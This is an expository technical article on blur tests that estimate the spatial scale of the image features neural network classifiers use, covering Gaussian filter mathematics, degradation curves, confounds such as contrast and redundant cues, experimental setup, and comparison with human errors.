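# Blurring images to find the spatial scale of the features a neural network uses

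## Gaussian blur, image scale and the degradation curve

A blur test estimates the size of the image details that an image classifier depends on. The classifier is usually a neural network that has learned from labelled images to map a grid of pixels to a class such as "cat" or "truck". Nobody writes the rule for this mapping by hand, so nobody knows in advance which parts of a picture affect the classification. People typically run the test to find out whether a network relies on fine texture, such as fur, weave or wood grain, or on coarse shape, such as the outline of an animal.

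In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues showed people and neural networks images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks tended to classify the images by texture, while people tended to use shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that this forced choice confuses the cue that stands out most with the cue a network depends on. They instead suppress one kind of cue at a time and measure how much accuracy the network loses. A blur test works the same way, except that it suppresses detail by size.

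The experimenter blurs a set of labelled test images by the same amount and counts how often the network still gives the right label, then repeats the test on the same images with wider and wider blurs until the network does little better than guessing. Plotted against blur width, accuracy forms a curve that generally falls, and the width at which it reaches some agreed level serves as an estimate of the size of detail the network needed. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, recently ran such a test on a large open network, with images 224 pixels wide. On a benchmark made up mostly of distorted pictures, accuracy fell from 78% without blur to 72% at a blur width of 2.5 pixels. That width has to be converted into a size of detail to show what kind of detail the network had lost.

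### From blur width to size of detail

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a bell-shaped kernel:

G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the pixel being blurred, and σ, the blur width, is the standard deviation of the bell curve. A neighbour at distance σ gets about 61% of the central weight, and one at 3σ gets around 1%. Software usually ignores everything further out for this reason, as the MIT textbook chapter *Blur Filters* explains. The weights add up to 1, so the blur doesn't change the picture's average brightness.

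The effect on detail is easiest to see with stripes. Take a pattern whose brightness rises and falls as cos(2πfx), where f is the spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per pixel. The blurred value at position x is the average of cos(2πf(x − u)) over all shifts u, weighted by the kernel. By the usual rule for the cosine of a difference, this splits into a part with cos(2πfu) and a part with sin(2πfu). The kernel is symmetric, so the sine part averages to zero. What remains is the original pattern, cos(2πfx), multiplied by the weighted average of cos(2πfu), and that average works out as

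exp(−2π²σ²f²)

A Gaussian blur lowers the contrast of a striped pattern without changing the stripes' position or spacing. Wide stripes (low spatial frequency f) lose little contrast because most of the kernel falls within a single stripe. Narrow stripes lose most of theirs because the kernel covers several light and dark bands at once, and they nearly cancel. Any image is a sum of striped patterns with different spacings and orientations, and the blur multiplies each one by its own factor. The blur is therefore a low-pass filter, which keeps coarse patterns and weakens fine ones.

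The factor never reaches zero, so some convention has to fix where detail counts as lost. A common one is the frequency at which half the amplitude survives. Setting exp(−2π²σ²f²) equal to 1/2 and taking logarithms gives 2π²σ²f² = ln 2, and therefore

f = (1/πσ) · √(ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.187/σ cycles per pixel

The astronomy paper *Combining high-contrast imaging with high-resolution spectroscopy* (2025) uses the same equation to define the cutoff of its Gaussian filter, but applies the filter to spectra instead of images.

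For σ = 4 in an image 224 pixels wide, the half-amplitude frequency is 0.187/4, or about 0.047 cycles per pixel. Multiplying by 224 gives about 10.5 cycles per image. Dividing 1 by 0.047 gives a period of about 21 pixels, so each light or dark stripe is roughly 11 pixels wide. The half-amplitude period is always about 5.3 times σ.

| σ (pixels) | Half-amplitude frequency (cycles per pixel) | Cycles per 224-pixel image | Period (pixels) |
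|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.187 | 42.0 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 0.094 | 21.0 | 10.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.075 | 16.8 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 10.5 | 21.3 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 5.2 | 42.7 |
| 16 | 0.012 | 2.6 | 85.4 |

These numbers mark the middle of a gradual falloff. At σ = 4, a pattern with 4 cycles per image keeps 90% of its amplitude and one with 19 cycles keeps 10%, so the transition covers more than a fourfold range of frequencies. Some engineers instead put the cutoff where half the power survives. Because power is amplitude squared, this lowers the constant from 0.187 to about 0.133 and the σ = 4 cutoff from 10.5 cycles per image to 7.4. Cutoff frequencies from two experiments are comparable only if both use the same definition.

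### Image size and resizing

The effect of a blur width σ, measured in pixels, depends on the size of the image. In the experiment by Wolff and colleagues, a σ of 2.5 pixels halves the contrast of detail at about 17 cycles per image when the image is 224 pixels wide. In a 64-pixel thumbnail of the same scene, the same σ would halve contrast at fewer than 5 cycles per image, and most objects would be hard to make out. Blur can be compared across image sizes by using the ratio of σ to image width. The object may also occupy only part of the frame. If a dog spans half the width of the picture, 10.5 cycles per image is about 5 cycles across the dog.

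Resizing a blurred image scales σ by the same factor as the image. If an 896-pixel photograph is blurred with σ = 4 and then shrunk to the 224 pixels the network expects, the effective blur width is 1 pixel. If the photograph is shrunk first and then blurred, the effective width is 4 pixels. Two experimenters using these different orders could both report "σ = 4", and their threshold widths would differ by a factor of four.

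Shrinking an image also blurs it, because a smaller grid cannot hold the finest patterns and resizing software averages them away before it drops pixels. *Uniform Resampling vs. Image Blur* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a Gaussian blur of width σ removes about as much detail as shrinking the image by a factor of 1.91σ. The rule comes from equating the band of frequencies that holds 90% of the area under the Gaussian's frequency curve with the band that the smaller grid can represent. Measurements on several image collections also gave a factor near 2σ. By this rule, shrinking from 224 pixels to 64, a factor of 3.5, is equivalent to a blur of about 1.8 pixels. When Wolff and colleagues made this reduction and then enlarged the images again, accuracy fell to 75%. It fell further, to 72%, with the stronger 2.5-pixel blur, as expected.

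The equivalence is only approximate, partly because resizing routines differ and a single routine's result can depend on the number of steps. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, shows that with common routines, halving an image twice generally gives a different picture from reducing it to a quarter in one step. To get a trustworthy σ, an experimenter therefore has to use one resizing routine throughout and apply the blur at the size the network receives.

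If the physical size of a pixel is known, σ can be converted to centimetres. Sahebi and Hill (2026), in *Scale‐space image analysis for mapping spotted knapweed in grassland ecosystems*, mapped an invasive plant from drone images in which each pixel covered 2.9 cm of ground. A blur with σ = 4 pixels therefore has a σ of 11.6 cm and halves the contrast of patterns with a period of about 62 cm. The plant's largest leaves are 15 cm long, so this blur would leave very little of an individual leaf visible.

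### Why Gaussian blur and not another kind

The simplest alternative to the Gaussian blur is the box blur, which averages pixels over a small square. A Gaussian blur always weakens finer detail more than coarser detail, but a box blur does not. Averaging three neighbouring pixels removes stripes with a period of three pixels, yet stripes with a period of two pixels, the finest an image can hold, keep a third of their contrast, with light and dark swapped. A fall in accuracy under a box blur would therefore be hard to attribute to any one size of detail.

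An ideal filter, which keeps every frequency below a limit and deletes every frequency above it, separates frequencies more cleanly than a Gaussian blur, but it can leave ripples alongside sharp edges in the image, an effect known as ringing. Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, warns against ideal filters for this reason. A network might respond to the ripples, and the experiment would then be measuring an artifact of the filter.

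Applying two Gaussian blurs in a row is also equivalent to applying one larger Gaussian blur, because their variances add. Blurring with σ = 3 and then with σ = 4 gives the same result as blurring once with σ = 5 (9 + 16 = 25). Each image in the series is therefore a blurred copy of the ones before it, and increasing σ only removes detail. Blur Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, uses the same series to divide a network's score among pixels. Even at σ = 0 the picture is not perfectly sharp, because every camera blurs a little. Shocher points out that no real lens produces an exactly Gaussian blur, but the variances still add. A photograph that already has one pixel of blur has about 1.4 pixels after another pixel of Gaussian blur, and about 8.1 after eight, so the camera's blur matters mostly at the sharp end of the curve.

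Scale-space theory, the study of images as families of ever smoother copies, gives these preferences a formal basis. Researchers in Japan worked out its axioms around 1959, and Western researchers rederived them in the 1980s. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Scale-space theory* gives the example of a tree, where "tree" is a sensible description at the scale of metres, "leaf" at a finer scale and "molecule" at a much finer one. A vision system has no way to determine in advance which scale suits an unknown scene, so the theory keeps all of them. Its central requirement, causality, is that moving to a coarser scale may remove structure but must not create it. A feature in a heavily blurred image should have a cause in the sharper image it came from.

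For a signal along a line, causality means exactly that the number of peaks and troughs never increases as σ grows. Lindeberg explains that the guarantee is weaker in two dimensions. Existing peaks never get brighter and existing troughs never get darker, but a new peak can occasionally appear. This can happen when a narrow ridge climbs all the way from a low hill to a higher one, so that only the higher hill has a summit. Blur flattens the narrow ridge faster than the broad hills, and the low hill becomes a separate peak. Even so, the Gaussian is the only kernel that meets the causality requirement, given the composition rule and some regularity conditions. Causality concerns only brightness, however, so a network can still mistake a blurred picture of one thing for a picture of another.

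Gaussian blur is not a clean way to remove texture, because it also disrupts contours. Burgert and colleagues tested several filters on 800 photographs, using the correlation between brightness gradients before and after filtering to check whether contours survived. At σ = 2, Gaussian blur left 31% of the high-frequency energy, but the correlation was only 0.58. A bilateral filter, which preserves edges by averaging only neighbours of similar brightness or colour, kept the correlation at 0.86 but left more of the texture, with 49% of the high-frequency energy. The bilateral filter is arguably better for testing whether a network uses texture or shape. But what it removes depends on the content of each picture, so it has no fixed frequency response and no width that converts into cycles per image. Gaussian blur separates detail by size, which only loosely matches the everyday distinction between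 texture and shape. For example, a zebra's stripes are coarse texture, and the crisp edge of a silhouette contains fine detail.

The σ axis can be unreliable at both ends. When σ is very small, sampling the bell curve at whole pixels approximates it poorly, and Lindeberg finds the results reliable only above a σ of roughly 0.75 to 1 pixel. When σ is large, the software's averaging window may be too small. If the user asks for σ = 8 with an 11 × 11 pixel window, the weights at the middle of each edge are still 82% of the central one. The result is close to a box blur with a true standard deviation of about 3.1 pixels, and a curve plotted against the requested σ would flatten out because of the window rather than the network.

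### The degradation curve and the threshold width

The degradation curve plots a model's performance against blur width. Performance is often accuracy, the share of images the model labels correctly. The curve starts at the value for unblurred images and falls towards chance, the value expected from guessing.

The threshold width is the blur width at which performance falls to a stated level. A usual choice is halfway between the unblurred score and chance, which makes tasks with different numbers of classes easier to compare. Suppose a network labels 90% of sharp images correctly in a task with 16 equally common classes. Chance is 6.25%, so the halfway level is about 48%. If accuracy is 60% at σ = 4 and 40% at σ = 6, linear interpolation puts the threshold width at about σ = 5.2. In a 224-pixel image, that corresponds to about 8 cycles per image, or a period of 28 pixels.

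The blur at σ = 5.2 weakens a broad band of frequencies, and the threshold width also depends on how much contrast the relevant detail had before blurring, so this result is not enough to conclude that the network "uses features 28 pixels across". The threshold width also doesn't capture the shape of the curve. A network whose performance holds steady and then collapses can have the same threshold width as one whose performance declines from the first pixel of blur.

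### Use and availability

Use means what a given trained network relies on, and availability means what any network could learn from the images, given how much discriminative structure (content that tells one class from another) they contain at a given scale. A network may not use everything that is available. Suppose two species of bird differ in both plumage and silhouette. A network trained on sharp photographs may have learned only the plumage and fail once the blur removes it. If a second network, trained on blurred photographs, tells the species apart by silhouette, then the silhouette was available even though the first network did not use it.

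Test-time blur, which means blurring the inputs to a network trained on sharp images, helps show which scales the network uses, though part of any loss may occur because the network has never seen blurred images. Matched training, which means training and testing a new network at each blur width, helps show what information is available at each scale. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, and concludes that the right choice depends on the application. Someone auditing a network before deployment, for example, needs to know which scales it uses. Sahebi and Hill's knapweed study examined availability by building separate classifiers from features at different resolutions. Fine features alone did better than coarse features alone, and the best classifier used both.

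## What the threshold width can identify in theory

A threshold width of 5 pixels seems to mean that the network needed detail of roughly the size that a 5-pixel blur removes. One way to check this is to apply the same test to classifiers simple enough that a line or two of algebra gives their threshold widths, and compare those widths with what each classifier uses.

### Contrast and size

Take a detector for a single bright spot on a dark background. The spot's brightness follows a bell curve of width s with peak A, and the detector reports a spot whenever the brightest point in the image exceeds a threshold τ. Because variances add, as Lindeberg also notes for this case, blurring the spot gives a wider bell curve with variance s² + σ². The blur doesn't change the total amount of light, so the wider spot has to be dimmer:

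peak after blur = A · s² / (s² + σ²)

The detector fails when this peak drops to τ. Solving for σ gives the threshold width:

σ* = s · √(A/τ − 1)

The threshold width σ* grows in proportion to the spot's size, but it also depends on the ratio of the spot's peak brightness to the detector's threshold. A small bright spot and a large faint one can therefore have the same threshold width. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the detector responds only to peaks of at least τ = 10. A small bright spot with size s = 2 and peak brightness A = 170 has A/τ = 17, so σ* = 2 · √16 = 8. A large faint spot with s = 8 and A = 20 has A/τ = 2, so σ* = 8 · √1 = 8.

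| Blur width σ (pixels) | Peak of small bright spot (s = 2) | Peak of large faint spot (s = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 20 |
| 2 | 85 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 34 | 16 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 4 |

Two features that differ fourfold in size can produce the same degradation curve if we see only the detector's yes or no. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020), which introduced Blur Integrated Gradients, notes briefly that, more generally, the blur at which a feature disappears depends on how much its pixels vary in intensity, and features with less variation disappear sooner. When the blur is much wider than the spot, the peak is roughly A·s²/σ², so only the product A·s² matters, and the test reflects the spot's total light more than its width.

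Contrast matters less for repeating patterns. Stripes with amplitude A and frequency f keep an amplitude of A · exp(−2π²σ²f²), and setting this equal to τ gives

σ* = √(ln(A/τ) / 2) / (πf)

The period now depends on contrast through a logarithm. With the same two values of A/τ, 17 and 2, the stripes that fail at σ = 8 have periods of 21 and 43 pixels, a twofold difference instead of fourfold. The difference is smaller because stripes contain a single frequency, which the blur weakens very quickly, while an isolated spot also contains coarse frequencies that survive. Fur and woven cloth behave more like the stripes, and a single eye or a small lesion behaves more like the spot.

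For the spot detector, a second measurement separates size from contrast. If the experimenter halves the contrast of every image and measures a new threshold width σ₂, combining the equations for σ₂ and the original width σ₁ gives s² = σ₁² − 2σ₂². At half contrast, detection of the small bright spot fails at about 5.5 pixels of blur (σ₂² = 30), so s² = 64 − 60 = 4. The large faint spot is exactly at the threshold before any blur (σ₂ = 0), so s² = 64. Both values match the spots' true sizes. A real network may compensate for low contrast or react badly to it, so the formula will not apply unchanged. But if halving the contrast changes the threshold width a lot, the width can't be a measure of size alone.

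Computer vision researchers met a similar problem when they tried to measure the size of structures in an image. *Feature Detection with Automatic Scale Selection* (Lindeberg, 1998) points out that a stack of blurred copies doesn't by itself indicate which scales matter. It proposes multiplying the derivatives of the blurred image by a power of σ. As σ increases, the result rises and then falls, and the position of its peak indicates a characteristic length. *Scale Selection* (Lindeberg, 2014) explains that for a bell-shaped spot and a suitable derivative, the peak is at σ = s. Contrast changes the height of the peak but not its position.

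The derivative, called the scale-normalised Laplacian, equals the slope of the blurred brightness plotted against the logarithm of σ, so it can be estimated from the table. The large spot loses 6 units of brightness between σ = 4 and σ = 8 and another 6 between σ = 8 and σ = 16, so its brightness falls most steeply at σ = 8, its true width. The small spot's brightness falls most steeply at σ = 2. An experimenter who records a graded score, and not just whether the label is right, could therefore look for the steepest fall instead of a fixed level. This would give the exact size only if the score were proportional to brightness, which a network's score generally is not. Even if it were, the measure could have more than one peak. In Lindeberg's photograph of a lamp, it peaked twice, once for the lamp and once for the bulb inside it.

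### Redundant cues

The spot detector had only one cue, but most photographs contain several. Consider a classifier that separates cats from dogs by adding up a fine cue, the fur, and a coarse cue, the outline. In a sharp image each cue has the value +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The classifier gives fur a weight of 9 and the outline a weight of 1, and chooses "cat" if the total is positive. If the fur pattern has a period of 5.3 pixels and the outline one of 85, blur halves the fur cue at σ = 1 and the outline cue at σ = 16. The score for a cat is then

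score = 9 · 2^(−σ²) + 1 · 2^(−(σ/16)²)

and the score for a dog is the same with a minus sign. To give the classifier a breaking point, suppose it guesses at random whenever the total is within 0.5 of zero.

| Blur width σ (pixels) | Contribution of fur | Contribution of outline | Score for a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 1.00 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 1.55 |
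| 4 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Accuracy stays at 100% until σ reaches 16, which shows that coarse detail is sufficient for this classifier. It doesn't show that the classifier relies mainly on coarse detail in sharp images, where fur supplies 90% of the score. For example, a sharp image with a cat's fur and a dog's outline scores 9 − 1 = 8, and the classifier labels it "cat". At σ = 4 the same image scores −0.96 and gets the label "dog", because the outline now determines the label instead of the fur.

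When either cue alone is enough, the threshold width reflects the cue that survives the most blur. A classifier that needed both cues at half strength or more would fail at σ = 1 on the same images, because the more fragile cue would be too weak. A fall in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than a flat stretch. Apart from any loss caused by the network's unfamiliarity with blurred images, a fall means that the classifier needed something the blur had weakened.

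Philosophers use the term overdetermination for cases like the cat's fur and outline, in which one effect has several causes, each sufficient alone. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies the idea to neural networks with a standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. Either rock would have broken it alone, so under a test that removes one rock at a time, neither counts as a cause. The test comes from David Lewis's counterfactual theory, on which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. Xu and colleagues explicitly base their account of explanation by perturbation on this theory. A blur experiment makes the same kind of comparison, so the fur appears to have no effect because the label would have been the same without it.

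Mueller writes about components inside a network rather than cues in an image, but the same logic applies. Redundancy is common inside networks. Engineers can often remove much of a trained network, or train a smaller one to copy it, with little loss of performance. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes redundancy as ubiquitous in both biological and artificial networks. It recommends developing suitable control conditions rather than giving up on interventions, since everyone who intervenes on a complex system faces the same problem, including neuroscientists who stimulate the brain with magnetic pulses.

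The easiest control for a blur test is to record the score as well as the label. Mueller concedes that several causes of one effect in a network usually add up, so that each makes a measurable difference even when none is indispensable. For example, the cat-and-dog classifier's accuracy doesn't change between σ = 0 and σ = 4, but its score falls by 90%. The experimenter has to use the raw score because a probability can hide the fall. If the weights were 45 and 5 and the classifier used the usual logistic function, the probability of "cat" would go from almost exactly 1 to 0.992.

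Raw scores can't show whether a classifier uses the outline on sharp images if it relies on the outline only when no fur is detectable. The outline then has no effect on how it classifies sharp images but determines how it classifies blurred ones, possibly with an equally high score. Mueller calls this preemption and cites examples from language models, in which backup components become active when researchers disable the main ones. He recommends adding causes as well as removing them. For images, that means combining the fine detail of one class with the coarse detail of another, as in the picture with a cat's fur and a dog's outline. A high-pass filter, which removes coarse detail and keeps fine detail, can show whether the fine cue is also sufficient alone. The coarse cue might also be something behind the animal, such as a sofa or a lawn, rather than the animal's outline. Only blurring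 the animal and its surroundings separately can show which it is.

### Detail that survives the blur

At σ = 2, the fur in the example keeps only 6% of its contrast but still supplies 36% of the score, because the classifier weights it so heavily. The more basic problem is that a Gaussian blur destroys no information in exact arithmetic. Its multiplier never reaches zero, so anyone who knows σ can divide each frequency by its multiplier and recover the sharp image.

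In practice, error prevents the blur from being undone exactly. At σ = 4 the multiplier for the fur is 2^(−16), so undoing the blur means multiplying by 65,536, which enlarges any error in the blurred image by the same factor. *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin, 2022) presents an image generator that works by reversing blur, and describes the limits of doing so. Gaussian blur is equivalent to letting heat spread across the image for a time σ²/2. This process is reversible only with infinite numerical precision, and any noise added to the blurred image rules out exact recovery.

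The problem is mild for test-time blur, because a network trained on sharp images had no reason to learn to undo blur. It is more serious for matched training. A network trained on images blurred with σ = 4 could learn to amplify the faint remains of the fur, and its good accuracy would then be weak evidence that the outline was informative.

Thomsen, Bucko and colleagues (2025) had to rule this out in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results*. They trained networks on simulated maps of matter and galaxies to estimate properties of the universe, such as how much matter it contains. Their simulations are unreliable at small scales, so they had to keep the networks from using fine detail. They used Gaussian smoothing rather than a sharp frequency cutoff, which produces ringing on the irregular patch of sky that the survey covers. But they noted that smoothing leaves small-scale information "merely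 suppressed, not removed". The limited precision of computer arithmetic destroys some of it, but the team chose not to rely on this and added random noise to every pixel after smoothing.

To set the noise level, they found the frequency at which smoothing leaves 1% of the signal's power, or 10% of its amplitude. (The paper's text applies the 1% to the amplitude, but its published cutoffs match 1% of the power.) They measured the average power of the smoothed maps at that frequency and added white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, with the same power. The signal is therefore stronger than the noise at scales coarser than the cutoff and weaker at finer ones. For a blur width of 12.5 arcminutes on the sky, the cutoff corresponds to a period of about 37 arcminutes, or 2.9 times the blur width. The changeover is steep, because at twice the cutoff frequency smoothing leaves only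 one part in 100 million of the original power. Even if the unsmoothed detail were as strong there as at the cutoff, the noise would be a million times more powerful than what remained.

Thomsen and colleagues also tested whether the balance between blur and noise matters. For one set of galaxy maps, they reached roughly the same cutoff with either a blur of 27.6 arcminutes and weak noise or a blur of 19.5 arcminutes and noise about three times as strong. The two estimates did not differ significantly, so when an experiment combines blur with noise, the cutoff frequency describes the information lost to the network better than σ does.

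Deleting the fine frequencies outright avoids the need for noise. *Massive νs through the CNN lens* (2024) uses this method to study how a network extracts information about the mass of neutrinos from similar maps. It transforms square patches of simulated sky into frequencies, removes everything above a limit and transforms the result back, halving the limit from one test to the next. A network cannot recover the deleted frequencies, but the method can cause ringing, as any ideal filter can.

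In ordinary photographs, pixel rounding can hide faint detail, as noise does. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. Suppose the fur pattern starts with an amplitude of 100 steps on a plain grey background. Its amplitude after blurring is 100 · 2^(−σ²), which drops below half a step at σ ≈ 2.8. If the experimenter then saves the blurred image as an ordinary file, rounding turns the fur into flat grey. If the blurred image goes straight to the network as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have much finer spacing, traces of the fur can persist until σ is nearly 5. Two laboratories could therefore apply the same blur to the same photographs but give their networks different amounts of fine detail because only one saved the blurred images as ordinary files first.

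Rounding hides faint detail less reliably than added noise does, because its effect depends on the picture. Where the background shades gradually from light to dark, many pixels lie close to a rounding boundary, and even very weak stripes push some of them across it, leaving a slight statistical trace of the stripes over many pixels. Added noise can also fail to hide stripes. A detector tuned to particular stripes can average over the roughly 50,000 pixels of a 224 × 224 image and find the stripes even when they are about 50 times weaker than the noise in any one pixel. It is therefore safer to compare signal and noise at each frequency, as the cosmologists did, than to judge by eye whether the noise hides the detail. Noise also lowers accuracy by itself, so the fair baseline is accuracy on sharp images with the same noise.

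### Averaging over images

The examples so far each concern a single image or kind of image, but a published degradation curve usually averages over thousands of images. Individual images can fail abruptly even when the average curve is smooth. Suppose a test set has 50 images of dogs and 50 of bridges, and the network labels each image correctly up to some blur width σ and wrongly beyond it. Half of the dog images fail between σ = 1 and σ = 2, and the rest between 2 and 4. Half of the bridge images fail between 4 and 8, and the rest between 8 and 16. There are many possible classes, so chance accuracy is close to zero.

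| Blur width σ (pixels) | Dogs correct | Bridges correct | All images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 8 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Overall accuracy falls 25 points each time σ doubles. No single image follows this pattern, although the overall curve resembles that of a network that relies evenly on detail of every size. At the overall threshold width of 4 pixels, the network already gets every dog wrong but still gets every bridge right.

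The same overall curve could also arise if each image became gradually harder to classify. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter can blur one image in small steps and note the threshold width at which its label first becomes wrong, ideally repeating this with slightly shifted copies. If all the copies fail at nearly the same width, the failure is abrupt. If a quarter of them fail at σ = 2 and half at σ = 4, the decline is gradual for that image. Because a label can become correct again at a larger width, it helps to record the widths of both the first wrong label and the last correct one.

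Per-image thresholds can also be used to check whether contrast is being mistaken for size. The experimenter can measure each object's size and its contrast with the background, then see which one the threshold varies with. If the thresholds for objects of equal size vary widely with contrast, the average threshold width can't be used to estimate size.

Per-class thresholds show differences that don't appear in the overall curve. Xu and colleagues traced how a network's score built up as an image went from fully blurred to sharp. For "maltese dog" most of the score appeared between σ = 3 and σ = 0, and for "steel arch bridge" between σ = 6 and σ = 3. The photographs frame dogs and bridges at similar sizes, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the fine detail needed to tell one breed of dog from another. That is plausible, but the spot formula suggests that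 contrast may also contribute, because a dark arch against a bright sky has high contrast and would therefore survive a wider blur.

If breed is the explanation, then the threshold width depends on the list of labels as well as on the dog. The network has to distinguish a Maltese from many other breeds, but there are fewer labels similar to a steel arch bridge. If the list had one label, "dog", for all breeds, the network would probably still label the same photographs correctly at wider blurs.

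Per-class accuracy curves can mislead in two ways. With 50 images in a class, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between classes may be due to chance. A network may also give most heavily blurred images the same few labels. If "jellyfish" is one of them, the network will appear to recognize jellyfish however blurred they are, even when it can no longer distinguish them from other classes. Counting how many images of other classes the network labels "jellyfish" at the same blur width reveals this error.

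## Blurring the test images of a trained classifier

Most blur experiments use test-time blur. It takes little compute because the network is already trained and the experimenter only has to classify the same test set once per blur width.

### Setting up the test

The blur widths usually form a roughly geometric series, because doubling σ halves the frequency at which half the contrast survives. In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026) used widths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 pixels on microscope images of cells from bowel cancers. The images were 40 pixels wide, so the 1.6-pixel blur is equivalent to a blur of about 9 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide.

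The table gives results for three of their networks. ResNet is a small convolutional network, CustomViT is a transformer designed for these tiny images, and UNI is a much larger pathology model whose last stage they retrained for the task. The score is macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1. It combines the share of a class's images that the network identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, and is averaged over all classes.

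| Blur width σ (pixels) | ResNet | CustomViT | UNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.554 | 0.917 | 0.780 |
| 0.1 | 0.554 | 0.917 | 0.780 |
| 0.2 | 0.553 | 0.917 | 0.780 |
| 0.4 | 0.552 | 0.913 | 0.779 |
| 0.8 | 0.528 | 0.843 | 0.673 |
| 1.6 | 0.445 | 0.598 | 0.465 |

The two narrowest widths added almost no information, because a blur of 0.2 pixels barely mixes neighbouring pixels. The series also stopped where the curves were steepest. All three networks kept more than half their score at the widest blur, so their halfway threshold widths probably lie outside the tested range. A better series would start near half a pixel, continue until performance is close to chance, and include extra widths where the curve falls fastest.

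Kagiyama and colleagues summarise each curve by fitting a straight line to accuracy against log₂(1 + σ). The slope depends heavily on the choice of blur widths σ. For example, CustomViT's macro-F1 falls by about 0.01 per unit of log₂(1 + σ) between σ = 0.1 and 0.4, but by about 0.46 per unit between 0.8 and 1.6.

The averaging window has to grow with σ to avoid the cut-off kernels described earlier. A window that reaches three standard deviations on each side is 49 pixels wide at σ = 8. Burgert and colleagues used an 11-pixel window at σ = 2, which stops at 2.5 standard deviations, where the weight is still 4% of the central weight.

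Near the border of an image, the window extends past the edge and the software must fill in the missing pixels. If it fills them with black, a pixel on the edge loses about half its brightness and a pixel in the corner about three-quarters. At σ = 8, roughly a quarter of the pixels in a 224-pixel image lie within two standard deviations of an edge, so this dark frame could affect the classification. Mirroring the image at its edges avoids the frame. Border treatment can also affect a network's accuracy when it is applied to the network's own filters. *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (2024) reports that, in this setting, accuracy on small photographs was higher with zeros beyond the border than with mirrored pixels. In *Graded Convolutional Networks*, Shaska (2026) placed handwritten digits on a larger plain canvas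 before blurring them, which avoided the problem.

Kagiyama and colleagues also tested whether the order of blurring and resizing matters. When they blurred the original image first, they multiplied σ by the ratio of the original size to the final size. With this correction, the order made little difference. At the widest blur, CustomViT scored 0.580 when blurring came before resizing and 0.598 when it came after, and the gaps for the other two networks were smaller.

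To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, Burgert and colleagues rescale accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and accuracy on the original images becomes 1:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Rescaling can change which network seems more robust. In the table above, CustomViT has the highest score at every width, but at σ = 1.6 it keeps 65% of its original score, while ResNet keeps 80%. ResNet started from a lower score, so it is best to report both the raw and the rescaled curves.

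The curve also needs confidence intervals. With 5,000 test images and an accuracy near 95%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, but with 100 images it is about 2. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared two compressed models on 100 images blurred at σ = 2 and could not detect a difference between them. The comparison used only images that both models had labelled correctly before blurring, which probably favoured easy ones.

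When two networks classify the same images, McNemar's test is more sensitive than comparing their separate intervals. It uses only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong, and tests whether one network is right more often on them. Neither method accounts for differences between training runs, which can be larger. Shaska trained one network design on three different samples of digits, and its accuracy at σ = 2 varied by about 14 points.

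### Blur and agreement with people

Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures, makes unusually human-like mistakes. Those researchers suggested that this might be because it had learned to generate images rather than only to label them. Wolff and colleagues thought the reason might be simpler. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They therefore blurred the test images of an ordinary classifier to see whether its mistakes would also become more human-like.

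Their main classifier was OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, which was trained on about two billion captioned images. It labels a picture with the class name that fits it best. They tested it on model-vs-human, a benchmark with 16 everyday classes such as bear, bottle and clock. Most of its pictures are distorted, for example by noise or inverted colours, and others are sketches or silhouettes. The benchmark includes answers from people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing.

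Error consistency measures whether a model and a person get the same images wrong. It is calculated as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images that the model and the person both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share they would agree on if their errors were unrelated, given their accuracies. An error consistency of 1 means they always succeed and fail together, and 0 means they agree only as often as chance predicts. If both are right on 80% of images, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.37. The measure ignores which wrong label each one chose, so a model that labels a cat as a dog counts as agreeing with a person who labels it as a clock.

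Shape bias is measured on 1,200 of the mixed shape-and-texture pictures described earlier. It is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. The calculation excludes all other answers, so a model could have a shape bias of 0.96 with 96 shape answers, 4 texture answers and 1,100 answers that match neither.

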